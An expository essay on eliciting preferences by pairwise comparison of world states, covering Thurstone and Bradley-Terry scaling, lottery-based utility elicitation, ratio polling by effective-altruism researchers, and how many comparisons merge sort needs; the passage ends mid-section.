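# Eliciting preferences by pairwise comparison of world states: scale, edge cases and inconsistent answers

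## Comparing two world states: the question and its assumptions

Pairwise comparison is a method for finding out what a person values. An interviewer describes two options and asks which is better, then repeats this with other pairs. After enough pairs, the answers may form a ranking and, under further conditions, a numerical scale. Psychologists have used the method on handwriting samples and on crimes, and examiners use it on school essays. A more ambitious use compares world states, meaning ways the world could be, as described to the person who judges them. A full set of answers would then record how that person thinks the world should go.

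For example, a planner might describe each possible future of a small town by average income, life expectancy and the area of forest around the town.

| Future | Average income per year | Life expectancy | Forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $50,000 | 78 years | 10 km² |
| B | $40,000 | 82 years | 10 km² |
| C | $40,000 | 78 years | 40 km² |
| D | $35,000 | 76 years | 5 km² |

Choosing between A and D is easy because A is better in every respect, so the planner learns almost nothing from the answer. Choosing between A and B is harder because the respondent has to weigh $10,000 a year against four years of life, and the planner learns something about how the respondent trades one good for another.

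### Why ask for comparisons

The planner could instead ask people to score each future from 0 to 100, but a point has no fixed value, so one respondent's 70 may be another's 50. *Rating or comparing?* (Gaudreau, Persaud and Tanrikulu, 2026) lists further faults of rating scales: over many trials, people shift their internal standard to suit the items they have seen, remember earlier ratings and try to stay consistent with them, and crowd their answers onto a few numbers. A comparison needs no unit, and it removes differences in severity between judges, since a harsh judge and a generous one can still agree on which of two items is better.

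L. L. Thurstone, a psychologist at the University of Chicago, gave the method its modern form. Experimenters had long asked people which of two physical stimuli was stronger. In 1927, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, Thurstone extended the procedure to any attribute about which a person can think "more" or "less", whether or not it can be measured physically. He applied it to moral opinion the same year in *The Method of Paired Comparisons for Social Values*. He gave 266 students all 171 pairs from a list of nineteen offences and asked them to underline the more serious offence in each pair, guessing if they had to. This is a forced choice, because respondents cannot answer "equal" or "cannot say". Thurstone then used a formula to turn the share of students who chose each offence into a distance between the two, which was larger when the vote was more lopsided.

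When the students compared homicide and rape directly, 56 per cent judged homicide the more serious. But rape ranked highest on the finished scale, which also drew on how each compared with the other seventeen offences. Thurstone acknowledged that the discrepancy might only reflect unreliable data. Whatever the cause, a scale built from many pairs can reverse the order that most people chose when they compared two items directly.

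People also defend comparisons on the ground that relative judgements are easier than absolute ones, but they assert this more confidently than the evidence warrants. *Critiquing the rationales for using comparative judgement* (2022), which examined the method's use in educational assessment, found that advocates appealed to a well-established psychological principle but cited little beyond Thurstone and the experimental psychologist Donald Laming. Laming did hold that every judgement is a comparison. But he added that such judgements are little better than ordinal, meaning that they give an order and not much more, and he spent much of the same book on how human judgement goes wrong.

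The length of the items also matters. Thurstone worked with items that a person can take in almost at once, such as a short statement or a handwriting sample. A judge who compares two essays has to remember the first while reading the second, and may fall back on an internal standard, which the comparison was supposed to replace. A description of a world is more like an essay than a handwriting sample, at least once it contains more than three numbers.

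Gaudreau and colleagues compared ratings with pairwise choices. Thirty-six people watched 58 videos of everyday objects falling, some of which behaved in ways their material should not allow. In one block they rated how expected each outcome was, and in another they picked the more expected of two. The two measures correlated strongly and were about equally reliable, and the pairwise choices were only modestly better at separating expected outcomes from unexpected ones. The result bears only loosely on world states, because surprise at a falling object is very different from a judgement about the future of a town. Still, it seems safer to justify comparisons by the lack of a unit for rating world states than by a claim that comparisons are especially easy.

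### Preference and the numbers that represent it

Decision theorists define preference and indifference in terms of one relation, a person's judgment that one option is "at least as good as" another. She prefers A to B if she judges A at least as good as B but does not judge B at least as good as A. She is indifferent between them if she judges each at least as good as the other. Her preferences are orderly if they meet two conditions, or axioms. Completeness requires that, for any two options, she prefers one or is indifferent. Transitivity requires that if she prefers A to B and B to C, she also prefers A to C, and that the same holds for "at least as good as".

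Neither condition is trivial. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) questions whether a person should be able to compare a world in which two more people learn to read with one in which two more people reach the age of sixty. Completeness is more plausible when the options are similar, as investment portfolios are, but world states vary about as widely as options can. A forced choice conceals this problem, because a respondent who has to underline one item in every pair will produce a complete set of answers whether or not she has a preference.

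The textbook chapter *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* treats transitivity as a requirement of rationality, on the ground that it belongs to the logic of words like "better". It predicts that experimenters will find violations in everybody if the series of pairs is long and complicated enough, but compares these to mistakes in arithmetic, which do not show that the rules of arithmetic are wrong.

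A utility function assigns numbers to options so that a preferred option gets a higher number and options between which the person is indifferent get the same one. On a finite list, such a function exists exactly when the person's preferences satisfy the two axioms, completeness and transitivity. The chapter explains why with a sheet of lined paper. Jill writes better options on higher lines and puts options on the same line if she is indifferent between them. Completeness ensures that she can place every option, and transitivity ensures that no option has to go on more than one line. She can then number the lines however she likes, as long as higher lines get higher numbers. Bouyssou and Pirlot's *Conjoint Measurement Tools for MCDM*, a survey of methods for decisions with several criteria, notes that the result also holds for a countably infinite set, an endless list whose members can be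 numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on.

Numbers of this kind form an ordinal scale, which gives only the order. If a respondent ranks the town's futures B, A, C, D, the utilities 4, 3, 2 and 1 represent her preferences, and so do 100, 3, 2 and −50. The sizes of the gaps are meaningless, so averages are too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example with two risky prospects, each offering two outcomes at even chances. The outcomes of one have ordinal utilities 2 and 4, and those of the other 0 and 5. The averages are 3 and 2.5, so the first prospect looks better. If the 5 is raised to 10, the order of the four outcomes stays the same, but the second average becomes 5 and the second prospect looks better. A planner who has only a ranking therefore cannot work out whether a gamble between B and D is better than getting A for certain. Bouyssou and Pirlot observe that the planner cannot use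 the ranking to predict an answer to a new pair either, except where transitivity dictates one.

On a cardinal scale, the sizes of the gaps between states also have meaning. The usual way to build one is to ask people about lotteries, which are options that yield different outcomes with stated probabilities. Frank Ramsey proposed the idea in 1926, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked it out in 1944.

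1. Give the worst future, D, the utility 0 and the best, B, the utility 1.
2. Ask the respondent to choose between A for certain and a lottery that yields B with probability p and D otherwise.
3. Vary p until she is indifferent. If that happens at p = 3/4, the utility of A is 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 0 = 0.75.
4. Do the same for C. Suppose she is indifferent at p = 0.3, so that C gets 0.3.

The gap between A and C is now 0.45 and the gap between B and A is 0.25. Unlike a ranking, these values let us say that the step from C up to A matters to her almost twice as much as the step from A up to B.

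The procedure assumes that she values a lottery at its expected utility, the sum of its outcomes' utilities, each multiplied by the outcome's probability. Von Neumann and Morgenstern derived this from four conditions on preferences alone. Two are completeness and transitivity, which must now hold for lotteries too. The third, continuity, means that for any option ranked between two others, some lottery over those two is exactly as good as it. The fourth, independence, means that if B is at least as good as A, it remains so when each is mixed with the same third option in the same proportion. Preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if some utility function u orders every lottery by its expected utility. Any other function that does this has the form a·u + b, with a positive, so it differs from u only in zero point and unit. Multiplying the town's utilities by 4 and adding 1, for example,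 moves D, C, A and B from 0, 0.3, 0.75 and 1 to 1, 2.2, 4 and 5. The gaps keep their proportions, as they do when one converts Celsius to Fahrenheit.

Not everyone meets the conditions. In a pattern that the economist Maurice Allais described in 1953, many people choose a guaranteed $2,400 over a lottery with a 33 per cent chance of $2,500, a 66 per cent chance of $2,400 and a 1 per cent chance of nothing, but also choose a 33 per cent chance of $2,500 over a 34 per cent chance of $2,400. The second pair of options is the first with a 66 per cent chance of $2,400 removed from each, so independence requires the same preference in both. No utility function gives both of the chosen options the higher expected utility.

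Even a perfect cardinal scale has no absolute zero, and different people's scales do not share a unit. Someone who finds all four futures dreadful could give the same answers, including those about lotteries, as someone who finds all four delightful. A planner who adds up different townspeople's utilities is therefore making an extra assumption, which the comparisons do not supply, about how to match their scales.

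### What the answer reports

The question "Which is better?" is ambiguous. A person may answer with the world state they would choose, the one they would like for themselves, or the one they judge better for everyone.

Suppose a retired forester who walks in the woods every day compares futures A and C. For himself he would like C, with its 40 km² of forest. He may still judge A better for the town, because most households are poorer than his and could use another $10,000 a year. Neither answer settles how he would vote if he sat on the council. He might vote for C because it suits him, or for A because he thinks it right. He might also vote for C against his own judgement because he had promised the voters to protect the forest.

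Amartya Sen drew a related distinction in his 1977 essay *Rational Fools*. According to Peter and Schmid's summary in *Symposium on Rationality and Commitment* (2005), he separated narrow self-interest, which depends only on the goods a person enjoys, from sympathy and from commitment. This complicates measurement, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), because choices reflect a person's concern for others, views on justice and moral commitments as well as their own good. It therefore does not seem possible to tie preference closely to both choice and welfare.

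Some economists define preference by choice, which would make the first reading the only one. *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* argues against them with the end of *Romeo and Juliet*. Romeo would much rather elope with Juliet, but he takes poison because he does not know that she is alive. Choices depend on beliefs as well as preferences. People also have preferences about things they will never choose between, such as whether a hurricane strikes Puerto Rico. Nearly all comparisons of world states are of this kind. No single resident can choose the town's future, so asking what she would choose means imagining that she has that power.

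An interviewer can reduce the ambiguity by explicitly asking for one reading, for example "Which future would be better for the people of the town as a whole, leaving aside your own situation?" Otherwise, two respondents who both answer "C" may have answered different questions.

### People compare descriptions

The respondent sees only three numbers describing a world and fills in the rest herself. An average income of $50,000 is compatible with near equality and with a few very rich families among many poor ones. She can't tell from the table why the forest is smaller in A than in C, or what the townspeople do all day, so one respondent may imagine a new factory where another imagines a suburb.

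Kenneth Arrow, an economist, required that a description include everything that matters to the agent. *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* illustrates this with a choice between a cup of coffee and a bottle of beer, which nobody can answer without knowing whether it is breakfast time or a hot afternoon after mowing the lawn. Thurstone had a mild version of this problem with his nineteen offences. Some students in preliminary trials did not know what the terms meant, so he had to hand out definitions. A few more words may be enough to describe a drink or a crime, but no description of a world state can meet Arrow's requirement, because almost any fact about a world could matter to somebody.

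More detail is not always an improvement, either. Longer descriptions are harder to hold in mind. And if the detail includes the alternative on offer, so that "A when the alternative is B" counts as a different state from "A when the alternative is C", then no option ever appears in two pairs and no set of answers can be inconsistent. To avoid this, the philosopher John Broome treats two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Applying his rule requires a prior view about which differences are worth caring about, which is part of what the interviewer hoped to learn.

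Even with the best possible wording, three difficulties remain. First, there are too many states. Ten levels for each of the three attributes already give 1,000 futures of the town and 499,500 pairs, and a serious description would need many more attributes. Second, some pairs may have no answer, because a respondent may not consider either the extra income or the extra years of life the greater good, yet not consider them equal. Third, answers can contradict each other. If she prefers A to B for the money, B to C for the longer lives and C to A for the forest, no assignment of numbers to the three futures fits all three answers.

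## Turning the answers into a utility scale

If a respondent answers every pair once and never contradicts herself, her answers give the planner only a ranking of the futures. To estimate how far apart the futures are in value, researchers have tried using how often people waver between two options, the risks they would accept, and their own estimates of how many times better one option is than another.

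### Values from wavering answers

Thurstone started from the observation that people are inconsistent. A judge who sees the same two handwriting samples on several occasions does not always pick the same one. Thurstone supposed that a sample makes a slightly different impression each time, that these impressions scatter around an average in a bell curve, and that the judge picks whichever sample makes the better impression at that moment. Let mA and mB be the average impressions that A and B make, and let sA and sB be their standard deviations, which measure how widely the impressions scatter. If the two vary independently, then

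P(A over B) = Φ((mA − mB) / √(sA² + sB²)),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. When the averages are equal, A wins half the time. As the gap grows, A's share approaches 100 per cent. This is a random utility model, in which each option has a true value plus random error.

The full formula also allows the two impressions to be correlated, as they would be if a judge in a generous mood overrated both samples. Thurstone calculated that solving for the many unknowns in this version requires at least five items. Most users prefer the simplest version, which he called Case V and which assumes that impressions are independent and have the same spread for every item.

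The main alternative is the Bradley-Terry model of 1952:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(uA − uB))).

Here uA and uB are the values of the two options, and the odds that A wins are exp(uA − uB) to 1. The only real difference from Case V is the assumed shape of the random error. *How to Analyze Paired Comparison Data* (Tsukida and Gupta, 2011) plots the two curves together and finds them so similar that the choice of model hardly affects the results.

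Suppose A beats B in two thirds of answers and B beats C in two thirds. In the Bradley-Terry model, each result means odds of 2 to 1, so each utility gap is ln 2, or about 0.69. Adding the two gaps multiplies the odds, so A should beat C at odds of 4 to 1, or in 80 per cent of answers. In Thurstone's equal-variance model, a share of two thirds corresponds to a gap of 0.43 standard deviations of the difference. Two such gaps make 0.86, so A should beat C in Φ(0.86), or about 81 per cent, of answers. The planner can check these predictions by asking people to compare A with C.

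Real answers rarely match so neatly. Suppose the planner collects thirty answers on each pair, and A beats B 20 times, B beats C 20 times, but A beats C only 18 times instead of the predicted 24. No set of values reproduces all three results. The usual solution is maximum likelihood, which chooses the values under which the actual answers would have been most probable. A computer tries values for A, B and C, works out the probability of each of the ninety answers, multiplies these together, and adjusts the values until the product stops rising. Only the differences between values matter, so the computer can set any one of them to zero. The Bradley-Terry fit puts A about 0.37 above B and B about 0.37 above C. Under those values A should beat B in 59 per cent of answers, B should beat C in 59 per cent, and A should beat C in 68 per cent. The fitted gaps between A and B and between B and C are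 smaller than those pairs' answers alone would suggest, and the gap between A and C is larger.

It also matters whether the varying answers come from one person or from many. Thurstone derived the law for a single observer who judges each pair many times, but in his study of offences he took the shares from a group of students who each judged every pair once. He considered the step from one person to many safe if the group "is not split in some curious way". On questions of value, groups often are split. If 60 per cent of the townspeople choose A over C, they may all find the choice close, or 60 per cent may firmly prefer the higher income and 40 per cent just as firmly prefer the forest. Either model would give the same small gap between A and C in both cases, although in the second case nobody finds the choice close.

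### When confusion is a poor guide to closeness

Both models assume that people often confuse options that are close in value and rarely confuse options that are far apart. Thurstone saw that this could fail. In *Equally Often Noticed Differences*, he imagined three handwriting samples, A, B and C, of increasing ambiguity, so that judges disagree more about B than about A and more about C than about B. If the spreads of their judgements are 1, 1.5 and 2.25, and B lies 1 unit above A and C lies 1.5 units above B, the formula gives 71 per cent for both B over A and C over B, although the second gap is 1.5 times as large as the first. He thought it reasonable to assume equal ambiguity for lifted weights that look identical, but doubted the assumption for school essays. It is even harder to defend for world states, because some futures are familiar and others are strange.

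A more basic problem arises when one option is plainly better. If a copy of future A differs only in having an average income of $50,001 instead of $50,000, nearly everyone who notices the difference will choose the copy every time. Under both models, such a near-unanimous vote implies an enormous difference in value, even though the gain is trivial.

Unanimous answers have no finite solution. Future D is worse than the others in every respect, so a sensible respondent never picks it. Lowering D's value always makes the observed answers slightly more probable, so the fitted gap grows without limit. Tsukida and Gupta describe several remedies. One is to ignore unanimous pairs, which they reject because it discards the information that people strongly prefer one option. Others are to credit the loser with half a vote, or to add a prior, an assumption made in advance that extreme values are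 unlikely. They recommend maximum likelihood, arguing that an option's results in other pairs will keep its value finite. But this only helps an option that sometimes wins, and D never does. The half-vote produces a finite gap, but not a very meaningful one, because it grows with the number of answers. Under Bradley-Terry, it puts A 4.1 units above D after thirty unanimous answers and 6.4 after three hundred, even though nobody's opinion of D has changed.

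*Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (Shubatt and Yang, 2024) offers an explanation of why wavering between two options doesn't always mean they are close in value. In its model, the ease of a comparison depends on the difference in overall value between the options, divided by the sum of their absolute differences on each attribute, weighted by importance.

Suppose a respondent thinks an extra year of life expectancy is worth $3,000 of average income. For her, B's four extra years are worth $12,000, but its average income is $10,000 lower, so B is better than A by the equivalent of $2,000. The separate differences add up to $22,000, so the ratio is 2,000/22,000, or about 0.09. For A and its copy with one more dollar, the overall difference and the sum of the separate differences are both $1, so the ratio is 1, the highest possible value. She will therefore waver a good deal between A and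 B, despite the $2,000 gap, and hardly at all between A and its copy, which are only $1 apart.

Shubatt and Yang tested this with choices between phone plans that had two to four different fees. Participants chose for an imaginary customer whose data use they knew, so the cheaper plan was always the correct answer. Each participant saw some of the experiment's 662 problems more than once. People contradicted themselves about 5 per cent of the time when one plan was better or nearly better on every fee, and more than four times as often when the plans involved the largest tradeoffs. They were also slower and less sure of themselves on the harder problems. The pattern remained when Shubatt and Yang controlled for the amount of money at stake, so closeness in value does not explain it.

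This is fairly strong evidence against reading choice shares directly as distances, at least when the options differ in several respects at once. Like Shubatt and Yang, one can build the difficulty of the tradeoff into the model and estimate the importance of each attribute from the same answers. In its basic form, their model requires a list of the attributes and assumes that an option's value is a weighted sum of them. That is reasonable for phone plans, but with world states, much of what the planner hoped to find out is which attributes matter and how they combine.

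### Values from lotteries

The lottery procedure in the previous section does not rely on confusion. The analyst varies a gamble's probability until the respondent is indifferent between the gamble and a sure outcome, which decision analysts call the probability-equivalent method. They also use a certainty-equivalent method, in which the gamble stays fixed and the analyst varies the sure outcome until the respondent is indifferent.

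Each method assumes that people take the stated probabilities at face value. But experiments have found that people on average treat probabilities below about one third as larger than they are, and those above one third as smaller, according to *Eliciting von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities When Probabilities Are Distorted or Unknown* (Wakker and Deneffe, 1996).

This can change a conclusion. In the earlier example, the respondent's answers gave futures A and C utilities of 0.75 and 0.3. Suppose she treats a stated chance of 0.75 as if it were 0.6, and takes 0.3 roughly as it is. The utility of A is then really 0.6, so the step from C to A shrinks from 0.45 to about 0.3, and the step from A to B grows from 0.25 to 0.4. The planner had concluded that the step from C to A mattered almost twice as much to the respondent as the step from A to B, but it actually matters less.

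Wakker and Deneffe's tradeoff method avoids the problem by making the probability cancel out. In one of their experiments, participants imagined having one of two diseases, without knowing which, and chose between two operations. The number of years they would live depended on the disease and the operation.

1. The common operation gives 5 years under disease 1 and 6 years under disease 2. The new operation gives only 2 years under disease 1. The participant states how many years it would have to give under disease 2 to be equally attractive. The average answer was 11.3.
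2. The analyst replaces the 6 years with the participant's own answer and asks again. The average answer was now 17.0.
3. Two more rounds gave averages of 23.1 and 31.5.

Take a participant who gave exactly these answers. Let w be the weight that she gives to disease 2, and 1 − w the weight that she gives to disease 1. Her first two answers mean that

w × [u(11.3) − u(6)] = (1 − w) × [u(5) − u(2)],

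w × [u(17.0) − u(11.3)] = (1 − w) × [u(5) − u(2)].

The right-hand sides are identical, so the left-hand sides must be equal, and w cancels. Going from 6 to 11.3 years is therefore worth as much to her as going from 11.3 to 17.0. This holds whether w is the true probability, a distorted version of it or a vague hunch, as long as it stays the same from one question to the next. Wakker and Deneffe gave participants only loose information about how common the diseases were, partly to show that the method works without known probabilities.

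If 6 years has utility 0 and 31.5 years has utility 1, the answers in between have utilities of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. Without distortion, the standard probability-equivalent method should give the same numbers. The twenty participants who also answered probability questions gave averages of 0.535, 0.698 and 0.875. In a parallel experiment with investments, the averages were 0.358, 0.563 and 0.793, also too high but much closer. The method did worse with years of life than with money, which is discouraging for anyone who wants to apply it to whole futures.

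The tradeoff method has its own drawbacks. It takes more questions, each with two gambles to consider, and because each answer is used to set the next question, an early mistake affects everything after it. Of the 54 people in the life-duration experiment, Wakker and Deneffe dropped nine, most of them because they preferred fewer years to more or left questions unanswered. They dropped four others for whom no lifespan was long enough to balance the last question. The method also needs outcomes that the analyst can adjust until the respondent is indifferent. A planner could adjust the area of forest around the town, but it is much less clear how to do this with a change of constitution or religion.

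Shubatt and Yang find that the apparent distortion of probabilities depends on the form of the question. When people state the sure sum that a gamble is worth to them, they seem to overweight small probabilities and underweight large ones. When they instead state the probability that makes a gamble as good as a sure sum, the pattern reverses. A fixed way of misperceiving probabilities could not produce both results. Shubatt and Yang's explanation is that people who find a comparison hard give answers closer to the middle of whatever scale they are using. With a scale of probabilities, this would make bad futures look better than they are and good futures look worse. This cannot fully explain the distortions, because Wakker and Deneffe's participants put even the best of the intermediate lifespans too high. But it suggests that a correction for distorted probabilities that works with one form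 of question may increase the error with another.

All these methods look for an exact point of indifference, and people are not steady enough to have one. Chen and Liu (2026), in *Eliciting Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error*, cite evidence that people who face the same risky choice twice repeat their answer only about 75 to 85 per cent of the time. Their method needs no indifference points. The respondent simply chooses between pairs of lotteries, and the model treats each choice as a noisy comparison of expected utilities:

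P(W over Y) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(EU(W) − EU(Y)) / σ)).

This is the Bradley-Terry formula with expected utilities in place of plain values, and with a number σ that measures how erratic the respondent's choices are. When σ is close to 0, she almost always picks the lottery with the higher expected utility, and when it is very large, she picks each lottery about half the time. For example, suppose future A has utility 0.75 and σ is 0.1. A 90 per cent chance of B, with D otherwise, has an expected utility of 0.9, so we would expect her to choose this gamble over A about 82 per cent of the time.

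Chen and Liu estimate σ and the whole utility function together by maximum likelihood. They require only that the function rises with the size of the outcome, flattens out as outcomes grow, and is nowhere steeper than a set limit, without assuming a particular formula for it. In tests on a simulated decision-maker, adding such restrictions improved the estimates. The restrictions make sense for money, but most have no obvious counterpart for futures that differ in kind.

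A perfectly consistent respondent is a problem here too. If some utility function fits all her choices, the estimate of σ shrinks towards 0, and Chen and Liu have to impose a floor. The model also doesn't correct for distorted probabilities. It treats departures from expected utility as random noise that averages out, but a respondent who always reads 0.75 as 0.6 will be wrong in the same direction however many questions she answers. The two approaches therefore solve different problems, and a careful study of world states would probably need elements of both.

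### Asking for ratios

The most direct approach is to ask people how much better one state is than the other. Nuño Sempere, of the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute, built a web tool for this and described it in *Simple comparison polling to create utility functions*. The tool shows two items and asks how many times as valuable the first is as the second. Each answer contains more information than a bare preference, and the method still works when everyone prefers A to B, because people can say that A is only 1.01 times as valuable.

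*Valuing research works by eliciting comparisons from EA researchers* (Sempere, 2022) reports how six researchers used the tool to compare fifteen pieces of research. All six belonged to the effective altruism community, which tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. The works ranged from an internet forum comment to *The Mathematical Theory of Communication*, Claude Shannon's founding paper on information theory. Each researcher spent one to two hours on the task. The tool chose the pairs by merge sort, a standard sorting procedure that avoids asking about every pair and prevents circular answers. The unit, with a value of 1, was *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, a paper that Sempere judged to be of roughly middling value for the list.

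Sempere had hoped that the combined answers would provide a trusted unit of research value, which forecasters could use to predict how the group would rate new projects. The six ranked the items fairly similarly, but their numbers differed widely. The range from the least to the most valuable item was 5.1 orders of magnitude for Fin Moorhouse, a factor of roughly 126,000, and 12.6 for Gavin Leech, a factor of about four trillion. The average range was 7.6 orders of magnitude.

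Individuals also gave inconsistent answers. Misha Yagudin judged item M to be twice as valuable as L, L to be 100 times as valuable as K, and K to be twice as valuable as J. These answers imply that M is 2 × 100 × 2 = 400 times as valuable as J, but when he compared the two directly, he said 33. M ranks above J either way, so these answers contain no cycle, but the two ratios differ by a factor of about 12.

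Sempere combined such answers with a geometric mean. For each item, he traced the chains of answers that led to the reference item without changing direction, multiplied the ratios along each chain, then multiplied the results together and took the appropriate root. If the chain and the direct answer were the only two routes from M to J, the result would be √(400 × 33), or about 115. The geometric mean is the same whether M is valued relative to J or J relative to M, but an ordinary average depends on the direction. Averaging 400 and 33 makes M worth about 217 times as much as J, while averaging 1/400 and 1/33, the values of J relative to M, makes it worth only 61 times as much.

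Linch Zhang, one of the participants, said that he had very little intuition about the effect of a piece of research unless he had thought about it deeply, because most of the effect depends on whether a specific chain of events happens, such as a funder making a better decision after reading a report. He added that this might just be an excuse for his poor rankings. Some participants were unsure what "value" meant. It could be the total good that came of a paper, the difference from what would have happened without it, or a fair share of the credit for a joint result. These can differ greatly for a discovery that someone else would soon have made. Zhang rated one of his own posts higher than the other participants did, but his rating of another was on the low side.

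Leech thought that the large disagreements probably came from differences in values and from facts that only some people knew, such as how many buyers of a book had read it. He proposed that the group discuss the items they disagreed on most and then answer again, but noted that this would work badly if some members were more persuasive or had higher status. He still defended his enormous range. He argued that a certain short wiki entry had 100,000 times fewer readers than Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, dealt with an issue at least a thousand times less important and contained a thousand times fewer new points, a combined difference of at least eleven orders of magnitude. Multiplying a few rough guesses in this way can produce an astronomical number that nobody would have reached by comparing the two items directly.

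Even with better-informed participants, ratios would have another problem, because "twice as valuable" only makes sense on a scale with a true zero. A scale for research arguably has one, since a piece of research can be worth nothing and the tool assumed that no item did harm. But the lottery scale for the town's futures has no true zero. It puts C at 0.3 and A at 0.75, which makes A look 2.5 times as good as C, but on the rescaled version in the previous section, which fits the same preferences, the ratio is 4 to 2.2, or about 1.8. The planner should instead ask about improvements, for example "How many times as large is the improvement from D to A as the improvement from D to C?" The answer is 2.5 on both scales.

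The statistician Jonas Moss reanalysed the six researchers' answers. Moss (2022), in *Estimating value from pairwise comparisons*, assumes that each stated ratio equals the true ratio multiplied by a random error. Taking logarithms turns this into a sum:

log(stated ratio of i to j) = log(value of i) − log(value of j) + σε,

where ε is a random error and σ measures how inconsistent the person is. Ordinary linear regression then finds the values that best fit all of a person's answers together. It needs only that some chain of questions connects every item to every other. Unlike a method that averages along selected chains, it also gives margins of error.

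For five of the six people, Moss estimated σ at between 0.86 and 1.04, so a typical answer was off by a factor of two to three. For Leech it was 2.22, or a factor of about nine. This was surprising, because Sempere had singled him out as generally consistent and as someone who had tried to be. Most of the excess came from a few extreme answers. In one case, Leech's direct comparison gave a ratio of 10 where the chain gave 50,000. Without four of his answers, his σ fell to 0.87, similar to the others.

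Moss was impressed by how well the six agreed, with a score of 0.70 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement. Sempere had looked at the same answers and worried about "garbage in, garbage out". Both reactions are understandable, because Moss measured agreement between the logarithms of the values. When the items differ by a factor of millions, two people can be a hundredfold apart on one of them and still agree closely by this measure. That may be enough to separate major work from minor work, but it would not be enough to decide how to divide a budget between two projects of similar size.

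They also disagree about how people should answer. Sempere suggests that participants review their estimates and adjust them to be more consistent. Moss advises against trying to be consistent, because answers worked out from earlier ones add no new information and let the order of the questions influence the result. He would let people answer each pair afresh, without preventing cycles, and would ask some questions twice. Moss's advice seems right if the aim is to measure what someone thinks now, but less obviously so if the aim is to help them reach a view they would stand by.

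The margins of error are very wide. Leech answered 36 questions, about a third of the 105 possible pairs. Moss's 95 per cent confidence interval for the value Leech placed on Shannon's paper runs from 135 to 150,222 times the value of the reference paper. Pooling the answers of all six people narrows the interval to between 44 and 10,740 times.

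## How many comparisons a list of options needs

With 1,000 possible futures of the town, there are 499,500 pairs, but the planner can skip most of them by relying on transitivity. How many the planner can skip depends on what the planner wants to know and how often the respondent makes mistakes.

### Counting the questions

Each of n options can be paired with n − 1 others. Multiplying n by n − 1 counts every pair twice, so there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, or 6 for four futures.

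Finding only the best of n options takes n − 1 questions. The planner keeps the winner of each comparison and compares it with the next option on the list. Fewer questions aren't enough, because the planner can't rule out an option until it has lost at least once, and each question produces only one loser.

A full ranking takes more comparisons. If we ignore ties, there are n! = n × (n − 1) × … × 1 ways to order n options, and at the start any of them could be the respondent's. Each answer rules out the orders that disagree with it. In the worst case at least half of the remaining orders survive, so k questions can separate at most 2^k orders. To guarantee a full ranking, 2^k must be at least n!, so k must be at least log2(n!). For example, four futures have 24 possible orders, and four questions can separate only 16 of them, so a method that always finds the full ranking needs at least five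 questions.

The table gives these counts and the time they would take at ten seconds a question, without breaks. Ten seconds is little time to compare two things as complicated as world states.

| Options | Best only | Full ranking, at least | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 (1.5 minutes) | 22 (4 minutes) | 45 (8 minutes) |
| 100 | 99 (17 minutes) | 525 (1.5 hours) | 4,950 (14 hours) |
| 500 | 499 (1.4 hours) | 3,768 (10 hours) | 124,750 (14 days) |
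| 1,000 | 999 (2.8 hours) | 8,530 (24 hours) | 499,500 (58 days) |
| 100,000 | 99,999 (12 days) | 1,516,705 (176 days) | about 5 billion (1,584 years) |

Computer scientists usually approximate the middle column by n log2 n, which is slightly too high for lists of this length (9,966 for 1,000 options). The logarithm must be base 2 because each answer has two possible values. Using base 10 would give 1,000 × 3 = 3,000 questions for 1,000 options, which is too few. 3,000 answers can separate at most 2^3000 orders, a number with about 900 digits, but the number of possible orders has 2,568 digits.

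A planner who wants a cardinal scale can skip the full ranking, because the lottery procedure needs only the best and the worst future to start from. Finding both among 1,000 futures takes 1,498 questions: 500 to divide the futures into winners and losers, 499 to find the best winner and 499 to find the worst loser. Each of the other 998 futures then needs its own series of lotteries. If every answer halves the range of possible indifference probabilities, seven questions narrow it to less than one percentage point. The total is 1,498 + 998 × 7 = 8,484 questions, almost the same as the minimum for a ranking. The planner learns roughly how large the gaps in utility are, but can't order futures whose utilities are very close, and the answers are subject to all the distortions that come with lotteries.

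### Merge sort and the pairs it skips

Merge sort, which Sempere's web tool uses, needs close to the minimum number of comparisons. It sorts small groups of options, then merges them two at a time by comparing only the top remaining option in each.

1. The planner asks about A and B. She picks B, which gives the list B, A.
2. The planner asks about C and D. She picks C, which gives the list C, D.
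3. The planner compares the tops of the two lists, B and C. She picks B, which takes first place.
4. A and C are now at the top. She picks A, which takes second place. The first list is now empty, so C and D follow in the order they already have.

Four questions were enough to rank the four futures. The planner never asks her to compare D with A or B, because both answers follow by transitivity. If she had picked C in the last step, the planner would have needed a fifth question, about A and D. *Utility Tools*, a software package that works with the output of Sempere's tool, applies the same idea to a partly finished set of answers. Its sorting function runs until it needs a comparison that nobody has made, then returns that pair as the next question.

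Adding a new future to a finished ranking also takes few questions. If 1,000 futures are already ranked, the planner needs at most ten questions to place another. The planner compares the new future with the middle one, then with the middle of whichever half it belongs to, and so on.

Inferring so many answers makes the ranking fragile. Suppose the planner starts with B and C instead, and the respondent misreads the question and picks C. The first list is then C, B. She ranks A above D, so the second list is A, D. In the merge, A beats C and comes first, C beats D, and B beats D. The final ranking is A, C, B, D. B, her favourite future, drops to third, below A as well as C, although the planner never asked her to compare A and B.

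A wrong answer can do much more damage in a longer list. If someone mistakenly ranks the best of 1,000 futures below one that should rank 900th in its first comparison, it stays directly behind that future in every later merge and finishes 900th, even if all the other answers are correct. Such large errors should be rare if people mostly confuse options of similar value, but a careless click can happen on any pair.

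The order of the questions can also matter when every answer is sincere. Suppose the earlier respondent with cyclic preferences (A over B, B over C and C over A) also prefers all three to D.

| First two questions | Final ranking | Pair never asked |
|---|---|---|
| A or B? C or D? | C, A, B, D | B and C |
| B or C? A or D? | A, B, C, D | A and C |
| A or C? B or D? | B, C, A, D | A and B |

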